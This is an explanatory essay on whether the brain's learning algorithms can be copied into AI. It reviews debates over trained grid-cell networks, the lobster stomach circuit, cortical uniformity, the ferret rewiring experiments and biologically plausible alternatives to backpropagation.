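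Whether a network developed grids depended mostly on how it reported its position. Networks that gave coordinates did not develop them, and neither did networks that, in the standard design, had to predict the activity of simple simulated place cells. Grids appeared only when each simulated place cell also had a ring of suppressed activity with particular proportions around its preferred spot, and real place cells show no such ring.

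The ring makes one spacing stand out in the target that the network has to reproduce. The width the researchers chose for the simulated place cells determined the grid's spacing, so the model did not predict it. Almost all the networks also had just one module, whereas a rodent has several. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would probably not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already discovered them.

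### The replies

The special target came from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues at Stanford, whose *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* combined trained networks with a mathematical theory of when hexagonal patterns should form. They answered the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that the theory correctly predicts when grids appear robustly and when they fail to appear.

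In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that the theory explains the target rather than path integration. They pointed out that the Stanford group had obtained grid-like units from networks that received no information about movement and therefore couldn't do path integration. Even where the theory predicted grids, only some networks formed them, depending on their random starting weights. The Stanford group had also released a program that produced square grids from simple place cells. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced its dropout or changed its learning rate, the grids disappeared but the network still tracked position well.

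Neither side's results support the idea that learning to track position is enough to produce grid cells. The two sides still disagree about whether the extra ingredients are reasonable assumptions about the brain. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for precise settings fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They see the unrealistic place cells as a more serious problem.

In their own explanation, the cells must distinguish positions accurately, be easy to update after a movement, and have low firing rates that are never negative. To get several modules, the measure of accuracy must also stop rewarding the network for separating positions it can already tell apart. Different research groups have obtained grids from versions of these requirements, so the result no longer depends on one special target. No model yet reproduces all the main features of the real cells.

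Dorrell and Whittington also describe a finding more relevant to copying algorithms. In two studies of trained networks, band cells, which fire in parallel stripes, tracked position rather than the grid cells, and the networks could do path integration without their grid cells. Such a network splits movement across a floor into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with a ring, much like the fly's compass.

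The brain seems to use a different method. Some entorhinal neurons fire only when the animal is at a point on the grid and moving in a certain direction, and their estimated connections are shifted as a two-dimensional version of the fly's compass would require. In mice, removing one type of receptor from this part of the brain disrupted the grid cells and impaired path integration but left other cells that respond to location intact. So a network can perform the same task as the brain and contain similar-looking cells but run a different algorithm.

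A good statistical fit can mislead in the same way. Researchers often test a network by using its activity to predict recordings from real neurons. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the prediction scores rose with the network's effective dimensionality, which measures how many independent ways its activity varies:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. Four directions with equal variation give a dimensionality of 4. If one direction has a variation of 10 and the other three have 1 each, the dimensionality is only about 1.6. A network with more dimensions offers more patterns from which to build a prediction, whether or not it works like the brain. Other groups found a similar relationship in studies of vision and hearing. Good fits still have value, but a higher score can't by itself identify the algorithm.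 Interventions such as Campbell's stimulation of D1 neurons are much stronger evidence, because they test what the circuit does with a signal that the experimenter controls.

### Twenty million stomach circuits

Even if researchers identify what a circuit does, a copy still has to leave something out. The lobster's stomach circuit illustrates what that involves. Part of this circuit produces a rhythm in which three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order.

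Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with three neurons and seven connections. They used five or six versions of each neuron, which gave 150 combinations, and five or six strengths for each connection, which gave 135,000. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, including the length of each burst and the gaps between them. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the natural range on all 15. These circuits included every combination of neurons. Six of the seven connections could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the seventh was weak in almost all of them, as it is in real lobsters.

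This helps anyone who wants to leave out biological detail, because the exact strength of most connections can't be essential to the rhythm. But the combination of strengths still mattered, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed. An engineer who took each value from a different animal, or averaged the values across animals, might build a circuit that doesn't work.

A model can't establish how much real animals vary. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned the conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, based on their own experiments and models. However, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports measured differences of two- to sixfold in many of the properties that matter for the circuit.

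These hidden differences become visible under stress. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* describes experiments on two species of crab. In normal conditions the rhythm is almost indistinguishable between individuals, but it broke down at different temperatures in different animals. In the cold it usually slowed before one type of neuron dropped out of the rhythm. In the heat it failed in too many ways for a single description to fit. A simple copy of the rhythm would match every crab at ordinary temperatures but would poorly predict what happens in any of them near its temperature limit.

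### From function to code

Byrnes uses the stomach circuit to support a general inference in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. It has four steps:

1. The brain may do useful things by mechanisms that nobody will ever untangle.
2. Something is useful to an animal only because it exploits a regularity in the animal's world.
3. People can understand that regularity and explain why exploiting it helps.
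4. They can therefore write ordinary code that does the same useful thing.

To support the first step, Byrnes describes an experiment from 1996 in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit. The circuit did its task with just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It relied partly on electrical side effects that a human designer would have avoided, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Neurons could have many such side effects, and evolution could have used any of them.

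Byrnes applies the same reasoning to glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell. He expects that removing them would break many of the brain's computations, but that evolution would have found another circuit to do the same job if glial cells had never existed. A copy of the brain's algorithm could therefore leave out a part that the brain itself needs.

He is most confident about the cortex, which he thinks has a clear overall job of building a predictive model and using it to choose rewarding actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, because an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in 499 others could have survived without any neat explanation. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because human intelligence is a known set of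 abilities to aim for. He thinks researchers already vaguely understand the cortex, but calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in a blog post called *Signal Processors Decouple*. A device that processes signals has to respond to its inputs and ignore most other influences, so the quantities that carry signals tend to be separate from the rest of its physics. An engineer can reproduce the device using only those quantities and the way each part turns inputs into outputs. Hanson's example is the artificial ear, which works without copying the ear's tissue. He was defending whole brain emulation, whereas Byrnes wants to copy only what the parts achieve together.

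Thompson's circuit doesn't fit Hanson's argument well, because its signals were not separate from the rest of its physics. But Thompson evolved it under narrow conditions, so there was little selection for working under any others. A crab's stomach has to keep working as the sea warms and cools, so selection would have favored separating the rhythm from the temperature, though only within the range that crabs normally meet.

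The third and fourth steps of Byrnes's inference are less secure. A rhythm is easy to program because biologists already know that the stomach needs one. Nobody can describe what the cortex does nearly as precisely. The description "build a predictive model" fits many learning programs, including some that need vastly more data than a person. A useful function may have a short explanation that nobody has yet found.

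The inference also works better for learning rules than for the skills they produce. People can recognise faces and understand speech, but programmers never managed to write clear rules for these skills by hand. They succeeded by writing short programs that learned them. The cortex may also acquire its skills through short learning rules.

### How much happens inside one neuron?

The units in most artificial networks add up their weighted inputs. A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branches that collect signals from other cells. If the branches do some of the computing, an engineer who treats the neuron as a simple sum will leave out part of the algorithm.

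In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. A network given the same inputs as the simulated cell needed five to eight layers to predict the cell's output accurately to the nearest millisecond. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

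This result shows that a simple sum is a poor description of the cell, and it identifies a likely reason. It doesn't show that the brain's algorithm needs all of the cell's complexity, because the networks had to imitate everything the simulated cell did, useful or not. A simple copy of the stomach rhythm would also fail if it had to reproduce the voltage of every neuron. A program also doesn't have to put the extra computation inside each unit, since several simple units can together compute what one complicated unit does. That would make the copy larger, and an engineer would still need to know what to compute.

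Evidence that dendrites do something specific is therefore more useful than evidence that they are complicated. 科学网's *神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes an experiment of this kind at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mice heard different sounds and had to work out a hidden rule. Once the mice had learned it, the researchers changed it without warning and watched them adapt.

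The team studied neurons in the auditory cortex with a microscope that can record activity in different parts of a cell. The apical dendrite, a long branch extending from the cell body, carried the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell body carried the sound it had just heard. According to the study, each neuron could therefore compare a guess with the evidence, and connections strengthened lastingly only after the guess had been right several times.

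If that is correct, an important step in flexible learning takes place inside individual cells, and a wiring diagram would miss it. The experiment doesn't show that adding this mechanism to AI could let it learn new rules from a few examples, although the report suggests it could. Programmers can already write code that compares a prediction with an input, but the hard part is producing a good guess about the rule. As the report describes them, the recordings show where the mouse's guess is represented but not how the mouse arrived at it.

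### Are the simple functions really there?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a more basic objection in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). Brains are so complicated that scientists have to simplify them to predict or control anything, and what they leave out depends on their purposes, their instruments and the mathematics they can handle. The success of a simplified model shows that the simplification was useful for a particular purpose, not that the brain contains a simple process underneath the biological detail. Chirimuuta therefore treats the comparison between brains and computers as an analogy, which can be fruitful without being literally true.

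One of her historical cases is reflex theory, which described the nervous system as a collection of simple reflexes. It guided productive research in the early twentieth century, even though the physiologist Charles Sherrington, its most famous proponent, called the simple reflex a convenient fiction. The reflex was partly a product of the laboratory, where researchers had cut away most of what normally influences an animal's movements.

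The objection applies directly to Byrnes's second and third steps. He assumes that the useful part of a circuit's behaviour exists independently of the scientists studying it, whereas Chirimuuta would say they partly create it by deciding what to ignore. The dopamine disputes fit Chirimuuta's view fairly well, because the evidence for a TD error depends on how modellers divide an animal's experience into states.

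For any function that engineers can test, a copy doesn't have to be faithful to the brain as long as it works, as artificial ears and TD learning programs do. But accepting an unfaithful copy weakens the argument that the software should succeed because the brain does. If the algorithm is a simplification that people made for their own purposes, the brain's success may depend on something they left out.

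Chirimuuta's argument is weaker where an intervention confirms a simple account, as it did for the fly's compass. That account may still leave out much of what the circuit does, but it is hard to argue that experimenters invented the circuit's compass function.

### What a wiring map adds

A complete wiring map narrows down which algorithms a circuit could be running. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connections alone that six unexplained cell types in the fruit fly belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and signal the orientation of what the fly sees. Experimenters can test these predictions by recording from the cells.

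*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combined a wiring map with a guess about the circuit's task. The team built a network with the measured connections between 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, used adjustable numbers for whatever the map didn't give, and trained the network to detect motion in videos. Its units behaved much like the corresponding neurons had in 26 earlier studies, although the team hadn't trained it on recordings of neural activity.

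The fly model is better evidence than the resemblance between trained networks and grid cells, because its wiring came from the fly and each unit had to match a particular type of cell. In the grid-cell studies, researchers could choose almost any architecture and then look for units that resembled neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in real brains.

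However, the method depended on knowing the task, and biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. Training the same wiring on the wrong task might set the adjustable numbers to values that no fly has. For most of the human cortex, researchers have neither a complete map nor an agreed task.

A wiring map contains no direct measurement of the cells' electrical properties, which may matter more than the connections it shows. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested this in 100 different models of the stomach circuit, all of which produced a normal rhythm. The researchers randomly changed either the strengths of the connections or the electrical properties of the cells, by up to the same percentage. In every model, changing the cells disrupted the rhythm more easily. The circuit is small and unusual, so this may not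 be true of the cortex.

Larger models have a similar problem. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, note that realistic networks of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available connection data. The remedy is to stimulate neurons and measure how others respond. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the fly's map to help with this. Its analysis suggests that much of the brain's activity involves small groups of neurons, and that these groups have little effect on one another. If experiments confirm this, researchers could study each group separately, which would be far easier than studying the whole brain at once.

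### When leaving something out is safe

Engineers can safely leave out a biological detail when they know what the part has to do and can test the copy in the conditions where they will use it. The artificial ear meets both requirements, because its users can report whether they understand speech, and so does a software compass for a robot. Neither device needs ion channels, and engineers don't need to know whether the original biology was simple.

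Researchers are guessing when they infer a circuit's function from the same simplified model they plan to copy, as they do for most of the cortex. A programmer who replaces each cortical neuron with a simple sum is guessing that the dendrites only help carry out a function that the program provides in some other way. The guess could be right, but the stomach circuit can't confirm it, because that circuit produces a rhythm, which is easier to recognise than a learning rule.

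Building a copy also tests which details matter, though success tells us more than failure. If a program without dendrites learns as quickly and as widely as a person, dendrites were not necessary for that ability. If it fails, it might lack dendrites, innate drives, the right training experience or an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Engineers can narrow down the cause by adding one detail back at a time and measuring whether learning improves. Beniaguev and colleagues did the reverse when they took out one receptor and found that the neuron became far easier to imitate.

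## Does the cortex run one general learning algorithm, and does anyone know it?

Nobody has a candidate algorithm for most of the cortex, so copying it would be much easier if every part learned in the same way. Engineers would then need to find one procedure for vision, language and planning rather than hundreds of specialized ones. An experiment on the whisker area of a mouse's cortex would also be evidence about how people learn to read.

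The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed something close to a single cortical algorithm in 1978, suggesting that the cortex consists of small modules that all process information in a similar way. He saw "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and he thought the same of the sensory areas. In his view, an area is visual because it receives signals from the eyes. Jeff Hawkins, who later built software based on theories of the cortex, called Mountcastle's article the Rosetta stone of neuroscience, according to Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. Mountcastle distinguished his idea from Karl Lashley's older theory of equipotentiality, in which one part of the cortex can stand in for another.

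### Is every part of the cortex built alike?

One of Mountcastle's reasons was that anatomists had found about 110 cells in each tiny cylinder of cortex, wherever they looked, as *The life of the cortical column* explains. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* puts the early counts at 80 to 120 neurons across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex (V1) of primates, which had about 270.

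Other researchers drew a standard wiring diagram, the "canonical microcircuit". The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, arrive in layer 4. From there they pass to layers 2 and 3, which exchange signals with layer 5. Layer 5 sends output to layer 6 and to structures below the cortex. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* notes that this diagram came from V1 in cats, and that researchers still don't know how well it fits other species.

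Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that V1 is a poor model for the rest of the cortex. It is perhaps the most extreme area, with very densely packed cells and sharply separated layers. Most other areas have fewer cells and less distinct layers, and some have no clear layer 4. In macaques and marmosets, the dendrites of one common cell type are also small and simple in V1 but larger and more branched in later visual areas. *Cross-Regional Gradient of Dendritic Morphology in Isochronically-Sourced Mouse Supragranular Pyramidal Neurons* reports a gradient in dendrite shape even in the small, thin cortex of the mouse.

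The hypothesis still has defenders. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* describes the similarities between areas as very strong support for a repeated circuit. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* argues for one only in the sensory areas, and suggests that a layer may be thicker in some places simply because it has more work to do there. But it accepts that the frontal cortex, which is central to planning, seems to perform different computations.

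Anatomy can't settle the question, because a network's wiring doesn't determine its learning rule. Engineers use backpropagation to train both image-recognition programs and language models, though the two have quite different layouts. The cortex could likewise apply one learning rule to many layouts. A copy would then need the rule and a set of layouts, which is more than Mountcastle hoped for but much less than hundreds of separate algorithms. To find out whether two areas learn the same way, researchers have to give one area the other's input.

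### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so surgeons can redirect the optic nerve before the cortex receives its normal connections. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut the auditory part of the thalamus off from its usual input and removed one of the structures that fibres from the eye normally reach. Some of those fibres instead grew into the auditory thalamus, which then sent visual signals to the primary auditory cortex along its ordinary connections.

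In a normal V1, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons respond best to similar angles. In places these angles are arranged around a point like slices of a cake, a pattern called a pinwheel. When the ferrets had grown up, the team showed them moving stripes and photographed the activity of the cortex. All four rewired animals had a map of angles, with pinwheels, in their auditory cortex. In two normal ferrets, the stripes produced no detectable activity there.

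The team recorded 42 neurons in the rewired area and 48 in the V1 of normal ferrets, and found no difference in how sharply they were tuned to angle. The rewired area's map was cruder, however, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in V1, and its zones were larger and less regular.

The connections within the area had changed too. An injected dye that travels along nerve fibres marked about 12 patches of connected cells in rewired auditory cortex, the same as in V1, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in rewired cortex were still larger and less regular than those in V1. Sharma and colleagues concluded that early input shapes the cortex significantly, but within limits.

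In a companion experiment, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether such an animal sees with its auditory cortex or hears light as a kind of sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferret to go left when a light appeared on its normal side and right when it heard a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went left, as they had for other lights.

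Brain lesions confirmed that the ferrets were using the rewired auditory cortex to respond to light. Destroying the usual visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made little difference, but after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets rarely responded to light on that side and still responded to sound. The rewired pathway also let them distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones, though less finely than normal vision does.

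Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think neuroscientists have long read too much into these ferrets by citing them as proof that the cortex can take on almost any job. They point out that detecting a light is a very basic task, and that nobody showed the ferrets using their new map of angles. The test with stripes of different widths goes somewhat beyond detection but didn't involve angles either. Makin and Krakauer also argue that the two areas were similar to begin with, because both receive signals from the thalamus in layer 4, amplify them through local excitation and sharpen them through inhibition. Sur's group had itself suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense they serve.

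That explanation is encouraging for the idea of a general algorithm, because Mountcastle's hypothesis predicts that sight and hearing share an operation. But the ferret experiments can't show whether the same holds outside the sensory areas. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex.

### What visual cortex does in blind people

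People blind from birth provide a natural version of the experiment. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one study, researchers disrupted this area with magnetic pulses from outside the skull, and blind readers made twice as many Braille errors as when the researchers aimed the pulses into the air.

Makin and Krakauer find the last result suspicious, because pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain area for touch in the reading hand. If the visual cortex merely helped with touch, it shouldn't matter more than the touch area. Pulses over the primary visual cortex impair blind people's processing of word meanings, so the errors may have had nothing to do with touch. Such pulses also affect brain areas beyond their target.

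Most of the activity is in later visual areas, many of which also respond to touch or sound in sighted people. After sighted volunteers learned Braille, reading it with their fingers activated an area known for recognising printed words. In blind people, these areas largely respond to the same kinds of thing as they do in sighted people. One region that responds to the sight of bodies also responds when blind people feel the shape of a hand. In another, the sounds of different kinds of object evoke patterns of activity in blind people that resemble those evoked by pictures in sighted people.

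Deaf cats show the same thing in reverse, with parts of the auditory cortex contributing to vision. In one experiment, three deaf cats were better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of their vision and at detecting movement. Cooling a part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds removed the first advantage, and cooling a different part removed the second. In this and a second study, cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on the cats' vision.

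So an area can often perform its usual function with a new sense, but there is little good evidence of one switching to an unrelated function. This may be because evolution specified each area's function in advance, which is close to what Makin and Krakauer believe. Or each area may learn its function, but learn similar things in everyone because its long-distance connections are much the same from person to person. An area connected to the circuits for using the hands might come to represent hands whether a person sees them or feels them.

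### Cannell's universal learning machine

In 2015 the software engineer Jacob Cannell used the ferret experiments and the studies of blind people to support a bolder claim. He described the brain as a "universal learning machine" that begins life with a rough architecture, a reward system, a learning procedure and a small library of simple innate circuits. In his account, experience supplies the rest, so recognising faces, speaking and reasoning are all learned. He thought the cortex was a set of general-purpose modules, and that the basal ganglia learn to route information between them, much as a program calls its subroutines.

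Cannell argued against evolved modularity, the evolutionary psychologists' view that the cortex has specialised modules. He called the rewiring evidence "decisive" against it, at least for the cortex. He also pointed to deep learning, in which simple general methods had overtaken hand-designed systems for recognising images and speech.

One objection is that the same abilities appear in the same places in almost every human brain. Cannell replied that this could mostly reflect where inputs arrive, with V1 becoming visual because it receives the signals from the eyes. The ferret experiments support this. Another objection is that brain damage often causes lasting disabilities, although a universal learner should be able to use some other region. Cannell answered that the damage also destroys what the region had learned, and that relearning everything takes time.

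Strokes around the time of birth are a hard case for that answer, because the child has years to learn everything for the first time. Yet most of these children develop lifelong disabilities, according to Makin and Krakauer. Some acquire normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they use the matching areas on the right, which are already active during language in most people. Adult mice show similar limits. After a small stroke destroyed the cortical area for one whisker, no additional neurons began responding to that whisker. Existing responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one.

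Part of Cannell's hypothesis is also very hard to test. He held that a brain's failure to learn something is no evidence against universality, because the brain might just lack the time or capacity, as an old computer may be too slow to finish a calculation it could in principle perform. That is logically correct, but a hopelessly slow learner could then be universal too, so an engineer learns very little from the label "universal". The useful claim is that the cortex learns many different things quickly by the same method, and the rewiring experiments support that only for the senses.

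### Does the cortex start out empty?

Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch is narrower than Cannell's. If it is true, evolution could still have designed the learning rule and the large-scale wiring in great detail, and cortical areas could differ from one another.

*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* separates this claim from the better-known idea that the brain is plastic. Plasticity only means that something in the brain changes permanently or for a long time under certain conditions. A program that repeatedly adds one to a stored number also makes lasting changes, but nobody would call it a learning algorithm. Evidence that experience alters the cortex is therefore not enough to establish the claim, which depends on what the cortex can do before it has had any experience.

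Byrnes thinks the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him, and that Hawkins probably does too. *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, comes closest to his view. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and from Joshua Tenenbaum, who models the mind as a set of probabilistic programs.

Some of the best evidence against learning from scratch comes from children born with dense cataracts who had them removed as late as age 12. They could see something immediately after surgery. They also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines drawn across converging railway tracks appear to differ in length. If the brain had to learn from visual experience that converging lines suggest distance, these children should not have seen the illusion.

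However, the cataracts may have let through enough light for some learning. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge this and cite a study of fish in which working visual circuits developed without any neural activity. But fish have no cortex like a mammal's, and Byrnes accepts that other parts of the brain come with working circuits. The body map in the cortex is also largely organised at birth, so a newborn's cortex is not randomly wired. It could still be a learner with well-organised inputs, because the thalamus delivers signals from neighbouring parts of the body to neighbouring parts of the cortex.

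### Mice, monkeys and people

Even if one learning rule serves the whole cortex of a mouse, the human cortex might work differently. In a theoretical article on how brains reorganise to support higher intelligence, Wack (2026) proposes four levels: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). Each would have its own architecture for producing feedback signals and sending them backwards through the brain. He argues against the assumption, held by many people who hope to copy the brain, that human intelligence comes mostly from having more of the same tissue.

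Researchers compared ten mammal species and found that in nine of them, a single rule relates the size of neurons to the density of their ion channels, the pores that carry electrical currents. Human neurons have fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack suggests that this saves energy for the long-distance wiring between brain areas, whose energy use rises faster than brain size.

The unusual human neurons are a real difference, but the four levels are an interpretation that depends on brains using feedback resembling backpropagation. If Wack is right, enlarging a copy of a mouse's cortex would not produce human abilities. The connections might still change by the same rule in both species, with only the feedback routes differing. In either case, an engineer would need to know the rule.

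### Which connections should change?

The main thing a learning rule for the cortex has to explain is credit assignment. A very small network shows why this is hard. It has one input, two middle units and one output. The input is 1, and both of its connections to the middle units have a weight of 1, so each middle unit has an activity of 1. The first middle unit is connected to the output with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1:

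output = (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

Suppose the right answer is 1, so the error is 1. To raise the output by changing the input's connections, the network should make the first middle unit more active and the second less active. But both units had the same input and activity, and both contributed to the same wrong answer, so nothing in either unit shows which way it should change.

Backpropagation solves this by multiplying the output error by the weight between each middle unit and the output:

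change in weight = learning rate × input × output error × weight from that unit to the output

With a learning rate of 0.1, and the output's own weights left alone, one step of learning gives the following results:

| Teaching signal | Weight to first unit | Weight to second unit | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same error sent to both units | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Backpropagation | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

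The second row is similar to a chemical such as dopamine sending one number to every cell. The network in this example would never improve, but it could learn from a single number if its units' activity varied at random. Each unit could then strengthen whatever it was doing when results were better than expected. With millions of units, though, the random variation of all the others hides each unit's effect, and learning becomes extremely slow.

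### Why neurons can't simply use backpropagation

The formula requires each middle unit to receive an error scaled by the strength of its connection to the output. In a brain, that strength belongs to a synapse on another cell. A nerve fibre normally carries signals in only one direction, so a separate fibre would have to bring the error back, and its strength would have to match that of the forward connection as both changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and nobody knows of a mechanism that copies the strength of one synapse to another in this way.

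Errors can also be negative, whereas a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. In an artificial network, the errors pass backwards without disturbing the activity that produced the answer. But feedback in the cortex changes the firing of the cells it reaches, so the error would interfere with the calculation. The standard way to train a network on a sequence is to store every step and then work backwards through the record, while an animal has to keep reacting as new information arrives.

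None of this rules out an algorithm that achieves nearly the same result by other means. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that the feedback connections don't have to match the forward ones. A network with fixed, random feedback weights still learned, because its forward weights gradually came to fit the feedback. If the feedback raises a unit's activity whenever the output is too low, learning at the output tends to strengthen that unit's forward connection until raising its activity does raise the output.

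Random feedback works poorly on difficult image-recognition tasks. But in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout and colleagues let the feedback connections learn their own strengths and nearly matched backpropagation on a large set of photographs. Weight transport is therefore no longer a decisive objection, though negative errors and disruptive feedback still need explaining.

### Errors as differences in activity

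Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) deal with those two problems together in *Backpropagation and the brain*. In their proposal, feedback is supposed to change a neuron's activity, and the size of the change is the error. In simplified form the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × input × (activity with feedback − activity without it)

If a cell would fire 10 times a second without feedback and fires 12 times with it, its error is +2. If feedback reduces its firing to 7, its error is −3, so the cell can represent a negative error without a negative firing rate. The synapse needs only information available in its own cell. But the cell has to keep its activity with feedback separate from its activity without it, either by having them occur at different times or by using different parts of itself. The large pyramidal cells of the cortex seem suited to using different parts, because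 much of their feedback arrives on the apical dendrite, far from the cell body.

Predictive coding is an older theory that gives errors their own neurons. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied it to the visual cortex in 1999, and later versions can also learn to give correct answers:

1. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer.
2. Error units report the difference between the prediction and the actual activity.
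3. The other units adjust their activity until the errors across the whole network are as small as possible.
4. Each connection then changes in proportion to the remaining error at one end and the activity at the other.

Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that under certain conditions these changes closely approximate those of backpropagation, although every connection uses only local information. However, the network has to settle before it learns. It also needs a way to represent both positive and negative errors, such as separate cells for each.

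### Changing the activity first

The third step makes predictive coding differ from backpropagation when the errors are large. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference is an advantage. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the pattern of activity it should have after learning, then changes its connections to make that pattern permanent.

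Their example is a bear that fishes in a river. When it sees the river, it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it smells the salmon but can't hear the water. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

A small network can represent the bear with one middle unit. The sight of the river activates this unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell. All the weights are 1, so both predictions are 1. The correct values that day are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

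Backpropagation blames the missing sound partly on the middle unit and weakens its connection from the sight of the river. This also weakens the expected smell, which was correct. In prospective configuration, the middle unit first settles at 2/3, a compromise between what it receives from the river (1), the silence (0) and the smell (1). At that level the smell prediction is too low, so the network strengthens the middle unit's connection to the smell while it weakens the other two connections. The following figures use learning rates (0.2 and 0.5) that reduce the expected sound by about the same amount:

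| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Song and colleagues found that this reduced interference helped networks learn from little data, from one example at a time and in changing conditions, as animals must. The principle also reproduced several puzzling results from learning experiments with people and rats. However, the networks were small compared with modern AI systems, and ordinary computers simulate the settling process slowly. Matching behaviour is also weaker evidence than measuring the teaching signals themselves.

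### Teaching signals in dendrites

Several laboratories have looked for those signals in apical dendrites. Lacefield, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites*, recorded from the touch area of mice learning to use their whiskers to obtain rewards. The dendrites responded to rewards, and large electrical events that spread through their upper branches gradually became linked to reward during training. Information about success therefore reaches even a primary sensory area. But the dendrites also responded to random rewards, so a single signal broadcast to all the cells might explain the result.

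To distinguish a broadcast from individual teaching signals, researchers need to know which way each neuron should change, and in most tasks nobody knows this. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues solved the problem by designing the task themselves. According to MIT, they linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a visual display through a brain-computer interface. The mouse earned a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active, the same situation as the two middle units in the small network above.

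The mice learned to control the neurons within a week. The researchers used a microscope to follow activity in the dendrites and the cell bodies. The dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals during learning, in line with the opposite changes their cells needed. When the team interfered with the dendrites to block these signals, the mice failed to learn.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the cortex does more than send every neuron the same signal of success or failure. It also goes beyond the finding in the electric fish, whose wiring matches two kinds of correction to two kinds of neuron in advance. No such wiring could have prepared a mouse for a task that the experimenters invented, so its brain must have discovered which neurons to turn up and which to turn down, though nobody knows how it did so.

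The finding doesn't identify the learning rule, because all the theories described above predict opposite signals for cells that need to change in opposite directions. The experiment also tested the easier part of credit assignment, since the chosen neurons were the network's output and controlled the display directly. Credit assignment is harder for cells that affect the output through many other cells, because the correct signal then depends on all the connections in between.

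Prospective configuration predicts that soon after a mistake, before any connection has changed, neurons should already move towards the activity they will show after learning. In backpropagation, the activity changes only after the connections do, so this prediction could distinguish the two. Researchers could look for this shift in animals with a brain-computer interface, though they would have to separate it from the animal's ordinary reaction to the mistake. Scheib et al. (2026) also connect rapid learning to how layer 5 cells combine signals in their apical dendrites, so these cells may be a good place to look.

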